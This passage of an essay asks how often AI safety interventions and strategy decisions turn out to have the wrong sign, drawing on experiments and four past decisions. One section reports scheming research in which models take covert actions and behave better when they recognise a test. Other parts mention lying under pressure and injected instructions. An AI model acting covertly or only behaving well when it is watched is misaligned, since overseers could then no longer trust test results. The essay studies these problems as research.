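| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The same general progress in language models raised all three scores, so these three mistakes are not independent. But both groups erred in the same direction, and the superforecasters did so despite a good record in other fields.

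A forecasting error, such as underestimating the speed of AI progress, can make someone wrong about whether a policy helps or harms, but only if the answer depends on what they got wrong. Suppose a government delays regulation for five years to gather evidence. The delay may lead to better rules if AI develops slowly, but the rules may come too late if it develops quickly. Protecting AI models from thieves, by contrast, is probably useful at either speed.

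### Predicting events and judging effects

All three studies score people on whether something was true or would happen. Judging whether a decision helps or harms also requires estimating what would happen without it.

Suppose an adviser estimates that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 12% without a merger and 10% with one. Each estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is

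√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points,

which is about twice the 2-point benefit she expects. If the errors follow a bell curve and she has no other information, there is a 32% chance that the merger actually raises the risk.

Now suppose that most of her error comes from misjudging how dangerous AI is in general, which affects both estimates equally. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error in the difference falls to 1.3 points, and the chance that she gets the sign wrong falls to 7%. She is now much better at judging the merger, even though she is no better at predicting catastrophes. Similarly, a safety engineer may be sure that seat belts will reduce road deaths in 2045 without being able to predict how many there will be.

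Skill at predicting events also doesn't guarantee skill at judging the effects of interventions. A forecaster who correctly predicted that Pakistan would test a nuclear weapon might have had no idea whether sanctions would speed up its programme or slow it down. The forecasting studies therefore give reasons to distrust high confidence about AI, but they don't measure how often people get the direction of an effect wrong. To measure that directly, researchers would have to ask people to predict the direction of an intervention's effect and then run the experiment.

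## Experiments on AI interventions that can be tested

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI coding tools in an experiment. Other researchers have tested AI help in a laboratory, methods of training models to behave better, and warnings about AI. These experiments involve the same technology as AI strategy and some of the same experts, so they form a closer reference class than medical trials. They also test premises that larger judgments depend on. For example, the expectation that AI will soon speed up AI research depends on an assumption about how AI tools affect programmers' work.

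### Coding tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Most of those who used AI worked with Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude models.

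The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Outside experts were further off, with the 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and the 54 machine learning specialists a 38% cut, although Becker and colleagues offered them money for accurate answers. Even after the experiment, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. They never did the same task both with and without AI, so they didn't see how long it would have taken the other way.

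The same programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect.

The programmers were also free to ignore the AI whenever they expected it to be useless. If they had cared only about speed and known when AI would help, having the option should not have slowed them down. Some may have accepted a slower tool because it took less effort. Others said the experiment had led them to overuse AI, but the slowdown was similar among those who reported normal use.

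This is a reversal in which the practice did worse than its alternative, at least on time, but the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been very small. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising from large, mature projects that the programmers knew well, where AI had less to add.

The result may already be out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither difference was statistically significant.

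METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others from taking part. The doctors who kept promising patients out of trials created a similar problem.

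If METR is right, AI did not speed up experienced programmers in early 2025 but did about a year later. The drugs tested in CAST are presumably as dangerous now as they were in 1989, but an AI tool tested in a trial may be replaced by its maker within months. Any wrong-sign rate for AI would therefore need to be reported with the period it applies to, and some of the judgments counted as errors would later become correct.

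Surveys can't replace the trials. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median reported gain was threefold in speed and 1.4-fold to twofold in the value of what they produced, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also reviewed seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

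### Help for novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies restrict what their models say about dangerous biology, partly because they fear that a model could help a novice make a virus. Models' strong scores on standard biology tests (benchmarks) have added to that fear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models actually help novices do such work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

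Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it. This null result is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. By a rough calculation, AI would have had to triple the completion rate for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

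During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

The trial doesn't show that restrictions on biology answers are pointless. It compared having no AI with using mid-2025 models that ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. A company deciding on restrictions today has to guess how much more current models would help, just as programmers had to guess about newer tools after METR's first trial.

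### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics believe that talk of AI wiping out humanity does harm by distracting from problems such as biased algorithms. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. If the critics are right, a funder who pays for warnings about extinction could be doing harm without seeing it.

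*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about catastrophe.

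The experiments didn't find the feared distraction effect, and with so many participants they would probably have detected a large one. But they measured how individuals reacted to headlines, and the critics are also worried about institutions. People can worry about several risks at once more easily than a ministry can fund work on all of them from a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the finding counts against a simple version of the distraction claim but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

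For a funder, the experiments remove one reason to expect harm from such warnings. They don't show that the warnings do any good.

### Researchers' ideas for fixing alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct test of AI safety experts. The study team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers for fixing seven alignment failures, which are behaviours that a model's developers don't want, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's false belief. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the failures in the wider study. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The team then trained a small model using each idea and measured the result.

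Unlike the medical counts, this test had no filter for surprising or successful results, because the team tried every idea it accepted. The researchers presumably believed in their proposals, as the wrong-sign rate requires. What prevents the study from yielding such a rate is its scoring. For each benchmark, the team calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

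closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A method that raises a model's honesty score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap, and one that lowers the score gets a negative number. The team then combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions and takes a root. It set the total to zero if any benchmark failed to improve or if the method significantly damaged the model's general abilities. A method with a score of zero may therefore have done nothing, made the model worse, or improved most of the benchmarks while slightly lowering one.

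For four of the seven failures, at least one human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities, but for the other three, none did. At least 4 of the 30 ideas therefore helped by this measure and at least 3 did not, so the share that helped is between 13% and 90%. Chen and colleagues plot the individual scores, which narrow that range, but a score of zero can mean that an idea was either useless or harmful.

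The results for deception suggest that the ideas varied widely in how well they worked. According to Anthropic, where two of the three authors worked, six researchers' methods closed 20% of the gap on average. Its summary implies that the best method closed between 60% and 70%, so the other five would have averaged only about 10%. A funder who backed one of the six at random would probably have been disappointed, but would not necessarily have done harm.

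The study mainly compares human ideas with those of Claude, which worked as an automated researcher and beat the best human idea on all seven failures after an average of 6.4 hours. This is a poor measure of human judgment, because Claude could revise its methods after seeing their scores and the humans could not. The best of roughly 150 scored attempts will also look better than it is, since some attempts score well by luck. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

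A second comparison is closer to a strategy judgment. Claude started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose its own direction in another 30. Expert advice about where to start made no detectable difference to the results, though Claude had read the published literature in both cases and could abandon the human idea after a fair try.

Alignment techniques can have the opposite of their intended effect. One of the human proposals cites an earlier case in which preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, cut a model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% on a small set of examples. The researcher chose a different method because of this published failure.

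### Training against scheming

A model schemes when it secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on training meant to prevent this. They taught models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. In tests unlike the training examples, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

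Covert behaviour became less common after training, as expected, but the trained models also showed more awareness that they were being tested. Further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduces covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model acts covertly in 1% of the tests it recognises and 15% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 10% of the tests, the measured rate is

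0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 15% = 13.6%.

If training only raises the model's recognition of tests to 90%, the measured rate falls to 2.4%. The training looks very successful, but the model behaves exactly as before whenever it thinks it isn't being tested. Researchers can try to make tests more realistic, or reject methods that make models more aware of being tested, as Chen and colleagues did with larger models. Both remedies require researchers to be able to detect that awareness.

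### Choosing between two research ideas

Funders and laboratories often have to choose between two plausible projects. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts make such choices. They showed experts pairs of competing methods from published papers, without the results, and asked which method had performed better on most of the benchmarks. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair.

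The experts' majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. On average, experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, so they evidently shared ideas about what makes a method good, but those ideas didn't predict results. Mathematical complexity, among other things, often misled them.

With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the result is compatible with Wiblin's 60/40. The best expert on each topic reached 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified those experts from the same answers, which inflates that figure. The sample was also difficult, and nine minutes is much less than a funder would spend on a large grant. Choosing the worse of two methods is a sign error only if the alternative is the other method. The usual comparison is with doing nothing, and both methods may improve on that.

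OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did better after studying past results. It was close to chance without special training, but after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers, it chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs and 64.4% of the 45 that the experts judged. The field is therefore regular enough to learn from, in Kahneman and Klein's terms, but researchers get too little practice with clear feedback because they see the results of only a few of the projects they form opinions about. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

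### Whether these results give a rate

The table leaves out the study of paired ideas, which compared methods with each other rather than with doing nothing.

| Study | What people expected or feared | What happened | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | AI would cut programmers' time by 24% | 19% more time | Reversed |
| METR's second trial | AI would save time | 18% less for returning programmers and 4% less for new ones, neither significant | Null, probably understated |
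| Hong and colleagues | AI would help novices in a laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Null |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Warnings of catastrophe would distract from present harms | No fall in concern about present harms | Null |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 ideas would reduce alignment failures | At least one helped for four of seven failures | Mixed |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Training would reduce covert actions | A fall from 13% to 0.4% in one model | Confirmed, size uncertain |

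Two of the rows concern harms that people feared, so they can't count towards a wrong-sign rate. Of the other four, one had the wrong sign. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.6% to 81%, which is too wide to be informative. Counting the 30 alignment ideas separately gives 33 cases, but up to 26 of the ideas may have been harmful, so the rate could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

These studies are also not a random sample. People remember METR's first trial because its result was surprising. Suppose that 10% of tested AI interventions have the wrong sign and that such results are five times as likely to become well known as the others. Among the well-known results, the wrong-sign rate would be

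(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 36%.

Papers that propose a new technique have the opposite bias, because researchers seldom write up a method that failed. The two biases would cancel out only by luck, so an average across a collection that mixes surprising trials with successful techniques isn't meaningful.

Most of the outcomes are also short-term proxies. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude tried to protect a model against instructions hidden in the material it reads, and saw the model's score on only one benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, which would have looked like a clear success on its own. On two other benchmarks meant to measure the same weakness, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

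Even a correct result about a technique doesn't show whether funding it makes the world safer. Suppose a company's AI agents do something dangerous in 4 of every 1,000 tasks, and a new training method lowers this to 1. The company may then trust the agents with more work. If it gives them 5,000 tasks instead of 1,000, the number of dangerous actions rises from 4 to 5. The method reduces the total only if use grows less than fourfold. No benchmark measures how a company will respond. The effect of funding also depends on what the researchers would have done without it.

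The experiments are therefore more useful for checking the premises of a strategy than for estimating how often strategies fail. For example, they provide evidence against the objection that warnings about extinction make the public forget about biased algorithms. But none of them tests the argument that merging AGI projects would help because a single developer would have less reason to rush.

### What a register would have to record

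A register of predictions and results could fill part of the gap. Medical researchers register trials before starting them, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result or change the main outcome afterwards. A register for AI would also have to record what people believed beforehand, because otherwise nobody could tell a reversal from a result everyone expected. The table shows what an entry for METR's first trial might contain.

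| What to record | Entry for METR's first trial |
|---|---|
| The action and its alternative | Permission to use AI tools, compared with the same kind of work without them |
| Who and when | 16 experienced programmers on large projects, with tools from February to June 2025 |
| Predicted effect | 24% less time (programmers), 38% to 39% less (experts) |
| Stated probability of the opposite effect | Missing, since the experts gave a single estimate |
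| Main outcome | Time to finish a task, including changes after review |
| Result | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| Effects outside the main outcome | Some programmers found the work less tiring |
| Later checks | A second trial with newer tools, probably biased against AI |

The most important omission from these forecasts is the probability that the effect goes in the predicted direction. An expert who predicts a 38% time saving may think a slowdown almost impossible or quite likely, and only the first view would be badly wrong if a slowdown occurred. If forecasts included probabilities, researchers could check whether the effects that experts call 90% certain go in the predicted direction 90% of the time, as Friedman did for statements about international security.

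The register should list every proposal that a funder or laboratory seriously considered and note which ones were tested and why. Otherwise it would have the same selection problem as the medical trials. It should also distinguish harm from no effect, which a score of zero in Chen and colleagues' study doesn't do, and state in advance the smallest effect that would matter.

It would take time to become useful. If the true wrong-sign rate were 20%, researchers would need about 250 independent cases to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, and about 60 to get within 10. Cases from 2025 might be of little use for judging the tools of 2028, so some entries would need repeat tests. METR already plans something similar for its survey. Respondents expect AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, and METR wants to ask them again then and compare their answers with that forecast.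 Both figures would be self-reports, so the comparison would be stronger if some respondents also took part in a trial.

Large strategy decisions could have entries too, although no experiment can test them. A government that planned to merge its AGI projects could first record its forecasts of how many thefts would be attempted, how much the companies would spend on safety and how China would respond. It could check those forecasts within a few years, and if most were wrong, it would have grounds to doubt its reasons for the merger.

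## What past AI strategy decisions show

Nobody kept such a register for the large AI decisions of the past decade, but some are now old enough to judge by what followed. People have argued publicly for years about four of them: early research on training AI with human feedback, a $30 million grant to OpenAI, US controls on chip exports to China, and Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. If hindsight can substitute for a trial, people who know these cases well should by now agree on whether each decision helped or did harm.

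### Research on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and it later became a standard part of training chatbots.

Christiano defended this work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post that drew long replies from critics. He had wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could take on harder problems, such as supervising models whose work people can't easily check. He expected more ambitious methods, such as debate, to need the same components. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

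Critics saw two main ways RLHF research could do harm. It could speed up the development of dangerous systems by making AI more useful and profitable, and it could hide problems by training away their visible signs. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* collects faults in the method itself, including the story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive text and ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such faults don't show that developing RLHF was a mistake, because the alternatives may have been worse.

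In the argument about speed, one critic estimated that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought this far too high until he learned that the critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase only 2% to 5%. He guessed that the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks of speedup from RLHF alone. Christiano thought that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped things up by a few days.

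Neither Christiano nor the critic measured the benefit of the research in the same unit as the lost preparation time. If the research also brought safety work forward by three weeks, and each week gained makes up for a week lost, then RLHF did net good by Christiano's estimate of the lost time but net harm by the critic's.

A proper comparison would require knowing what would have happened if Christiano's group had worked on something else. He thinks other researchers would have developed RLHF anyway. A commenter replied that the work was then neutral at best, since it either changed nothing or, if others wouldn't have developed RLHF, did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefits. He is right, but doing it sooner brings forward the harm as well as the benefits. If others would have developed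 RLHF a year later, his group brought about a year's worth of both.

Two OpenAI models came closest to providing a control group. OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 on answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, but commenters noted that the underlying data may have differed too. The critic preferred to compare ChatGPT with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in early 2023. The critic believed Microsoft had trained Bing without RLHF, while another commenter blamed its behavior on poor training in general. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of RLHF, because each involves only two products that differ in several ways.

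### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Karnofsky, who ran the organization, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research it funded. It hoped to increase safety work at a leading laboratory and make such work more respectable elsewhere.

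In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy didn't discuss the main danger that critics later raised, which is that it was helping OpenAI speed up AI. It did mention doubts about OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely. It thought this strategy might reduce the risks, but might increase them if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret.

In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel asked Karnofsky about the claim that the grant had done harm. Karnofsky did not accept that it was net negative. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he said OpenAI had also set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. The transcript garbles his sentence comparing the grant with the funder's other grants, so it is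 unclear whether he ranks it among the better ones.

Karnofsky pointed out that the effect of the grant is a separate question from the effect of OpenAI. OpenAI could be bad for the world and the grant still good, if his presence on the board made the company less dangerous. OpenAI had other large sources of money and would probably have survived without the grant, so the relevant comparison is with an OpenAI that had someone else in Karnofsky's seat. An outsider would need to know which board decisions he changed to make that comparison, and neither the grant page nor the interview lists any.

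Karnofsky also told Patel that his job is to find ten things to do and have nine of them "fail embarrassingly", in the hope that one success makes up for the rest. On this approach, a grant that achieves nothing may still have been a good bet, but a grant that does harm cancels out part of what the successes gain.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The government said it wanted to keep China from using such chips for advanced weapons, military planning and surveillance. Jake Sullivan, then the president's national security adviser, had said weeks earlier that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Supporters expect the shortage of chips to slow China's progress in military and advanced AI, while critics expect the controls to push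 China into building a chip industry that no longer depends on American suppliers.

The evidence on how many chips the controls denied China is mixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first rules. The controls evidently did not stop DeepSeek from building a strong model, but the US government had banned H800 sales to China in October 2023, so V3 is a poor test of the later rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Smuggling weakened the controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

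Evidence on domestic substitution is also hard to interpret. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he warned that China was catching up quickly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50%, and called the controls a failure. Huang has a reason to criticize the controls, because Nvidia loses sales under them. Market share also doesn't measure how much computing power China lost. Suppose China starts with 95 Nvidia chips and 5 of its own. Nvidia's share would fall to 50% if China then got 5 of each, a 90% cut in its supply, but also if it got 50 of each, which would leave its supply unchanged.

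Even with a full count of China's chips, judging the controls' effect would require an estimate of how many it would have had without them. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, so Huawei would have expanded to some extent anyway. The policy also kept changing. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the one it had been making for China. Informed people still disagree about the controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to keep them while it seeks cooperation with China on AI safety (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

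### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Making the promise and dropping it are separate decisions to judge, since someone could think Anthropic was right to make it and wrong to break it, or that the company should never have made it.

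Anthropic (2026) reviewed how well its policy had met its aims. One aim was to make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and the company says this worked. The company introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025. Another aim was for other companies to copy the policy, and Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Laws in California and New York now require developers to publish such frameworks.

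Two other hopes mostly failed. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, stronger models were available. The federal government also acted slowly on AI safety. The safeguards planned for future models might be impossible for one company alone, and a RAND report described the highest level of security it considered as "currently not possible".

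Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a simpler reason. He told *Time* that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if it stopped training models while competitors raced ahead, according to Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic*. Another reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force an expensive pause. The change came a day after the defence secretary gave Amodei a deadline to loosen the company's restrictions on military use, but a source told CNN that the two were unrelated.

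Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic after it made the promise, advocated the change and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding precommitment. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had always seen such policies as a route to regulation, and that his earlier writing allowed for "escape clauses" in case a less careful competitor got close to building more capable models. He also asked who exactly had promised what. The first critic replied that Anthropic could have written such a condition into the policy but had presented it as unconditional. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the change as a question of trust.

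Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Supporters of the February decision can argue that Anthropic didn't need the promise to slow down, but critics can reply that the company chose the timing and length of the delay, which is what the promise was meant to prevent. Nobody knows whether the old policy would have led to an earlier or longer pause.

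*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. This is some evidence against the view that a company can't afford to slow down alone, but a six-week delay is short, and Amodei called such delays costly.

### The four cases compared

| | Human feedback research | OpenAI grant | Chip controls | Promise to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
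| Stated aim | A working basis for harder safety research | A say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance | Keep advanced chips from China's military and security services | Keep safeguards ahead of capabilities |
| Route to benefit | Researchers find and fix real failures sooner | Safer choices at a leading laboratory | Slower Chinese progress and a longer American lead | Stronger safeguards, which other companies copy |
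| Route to harm | More profitable AI and a faster race | Money and prestige for a company that speeds up AI | A Chinese chip industry free of American suppliers | False reassurance, or careless rivals in front |
| Evidence since | Wide use in chatbots | OpenAI became a leader, but the board seat's effect is unknown | Fewer chips, with smuggling and growing domestic output | Safeguards built and policies copied, then promise dropped |
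| Comparison needed | The same years without Christiano's group | OpenAI with another board member | China's chip supply without controls | Anthropic without a promise from 2023, or still bound by it after February 2026 |
| Agreement on the sign? | No | No | No | No, for either making or dropping it |

### Why the verdicts remain disputed

AI strategy decisions have no control group, so people judge them by imagining what would have happened under a different decision. Karnofsky imagines a less careful company in OpenAI's place, Kaplan imagines competitors racing ahead of a paused Anthropic, and critics of RLHF imagine a slower race. These alternatives are all plausible, and each person's verdict depends heavily on which one they choose.

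New evidence doesn't necessarily bring the verdicts closer together, because people interpret it using their existing assumptions. When Anthropic dropped its promise, a critic concluded that safety advocates should have asked governments for direct limits on AI development from the start rather than building policies around conditional pauses. Karnofsky concluded that there was too little political will for any slowdown, and that this counted even more strongly against campaigns for an immediate pause. At least one participant did change sides, writing that the critic's view of conditional-pause policies had "aged better than mine".

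The most important outcomes also haven't happened yet. None of the four decisions has an agreed date for judging it, and each new event can change the verdict. In 2020, someone could have called RLHF a useful research method with little commercial importance, but ChatGPT made that view much harder to defend two years later. A serious accident with a model trained with RLHF, or a disaster that RLHF prevented, could change the verdict again.

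Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew what had happened. Christiano thought it plausibly good that ChatGPT alerted people to AI sooner, while his critic mainly saw a race between Google and Microsoft. A longer American lead counts as a benefit of the chip controls only for people who want the United States to lead. Some critics of Anthropic object to the broken promise itself, so proof that breaking it lowered the risk of catastrophe would not fully answer them.

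The people who know most about these decisions are often the ones who made them. Christiano was judging his own research and Karnofsky his own grant. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that Karnofsky, whose wife is an Anthropic co-founder, stood to become very rich when the company sold shares. It did so in November 2026, and Scripps News put its value at around $1.3 trillion. This financial stake makes his agreement with the decision weak evidence that it was good, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

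### Scoring the steps along the way

In hindsight, it is easier to judge whether a decision achieved its intermediate aims, the results that supporters expected on the way to the final benefit, than to judge its final effect. For example, anyone can check whether other companies copied Anthropic's policy without knowing whether the copying will prevent a catastrophe. But calculating the wrong-sign rate requires knowing whether each decision makes things turn out better or worse than they otherwise would have.

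| Intermediate aim | Did it happen? | Did the decision cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF works on language models | Yes | Probably sped it up |
| RLHF soon leads to methods such as debate | No, it took much larger models than Christiano expected | Does not arise |
| OpenAI remains a leading laboratory | Yes | Probably little, given its other funding |
| OpenAI acts differently because of the board seat | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
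| China gets fewer advanced chips | Yes, by an uncertain amount | Largely |
| Anthropic builds stronger safeguards | Yes | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Other companies adopt similar policies | Yes | Partly |
| Danger thresholds lead governments to act | Mostly no | Does not arise |

By this standard, three of the four decisions can be scored on an aim that was central to them, though none can be scored on its final effect. The exception is the grant. Open Philanthropy asked good follow-up questions in 2017, including whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but the public record is only enough to answer the easier question of whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory.

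The last column is harder to fill in than the middle one. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. If so, competition for staff could explain why safety policies spread. But the British government also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so some companies would probably have published them without Anthropic's example.

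Some of these scores are unfavourable, which shows that the exercise is informative. Christiano admits that he expected debate to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. He considers this the best argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have waited for larger models and meanwhile studied methods that worked on small ones. Anthropic also concedes that its thresholds did not produce the agreement it had hoped for.

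A failed intermediate aim usually reveals more about the sign than a successful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chip controls have a 50% chance of substantially reducing China's computing power. If they do, there is a 60% chance that the final effect is good. If they don't, they mostly just encourage Chinese chipmakers, and the chance of a good effect is 10%. Before any evidence comes in, the chance that the controls do good is

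0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

If China's computing power doesn't fall, the chance that the controls are justified drops to 10%. If it does fall, the chance rises only to 60%, because people still dispute whether slowing China makes the world safer, and measuring computing power doesn't resolve that dispute. The heart drugs in CAST also achieved their intermediate aim, suppressing arrhythmias, but they increased deaths.

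When Anthropic dropped its promise, it set public goals instead and said it would grade itself on them. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, set in February 2026, was to find ways around the company's own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, and reported in October 2026 that it had succeeded. This is close to an entry in the register that AI strategy lacks, although the company both chose the goal and graded the result. Meeting the goal shows that Anthropic got better at testing one kind of safeguard, but it doesn't show that dropping the promise was right.

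### Why four cases give no rate

These four cases are too few to give a useful estimate of the wrong-sign rate, even if it were known whether each decision did harm. If two did, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from 7% to 93%. If none did, the interval would still extend up to 60%.

Those intervals also assume a random sample, but these cases are well known because they had large effects and people disagreed about them. One drew a 39-comment argument about whether it shortened the time left to humanity. Decisions that had little effect, such as a grant for a report that was soon forgotten, don't get that attention and so are missing from the sample. Obviously sensible decisions are missing too, just as the medical trials leave out obviously useful treatments such as ventilators.

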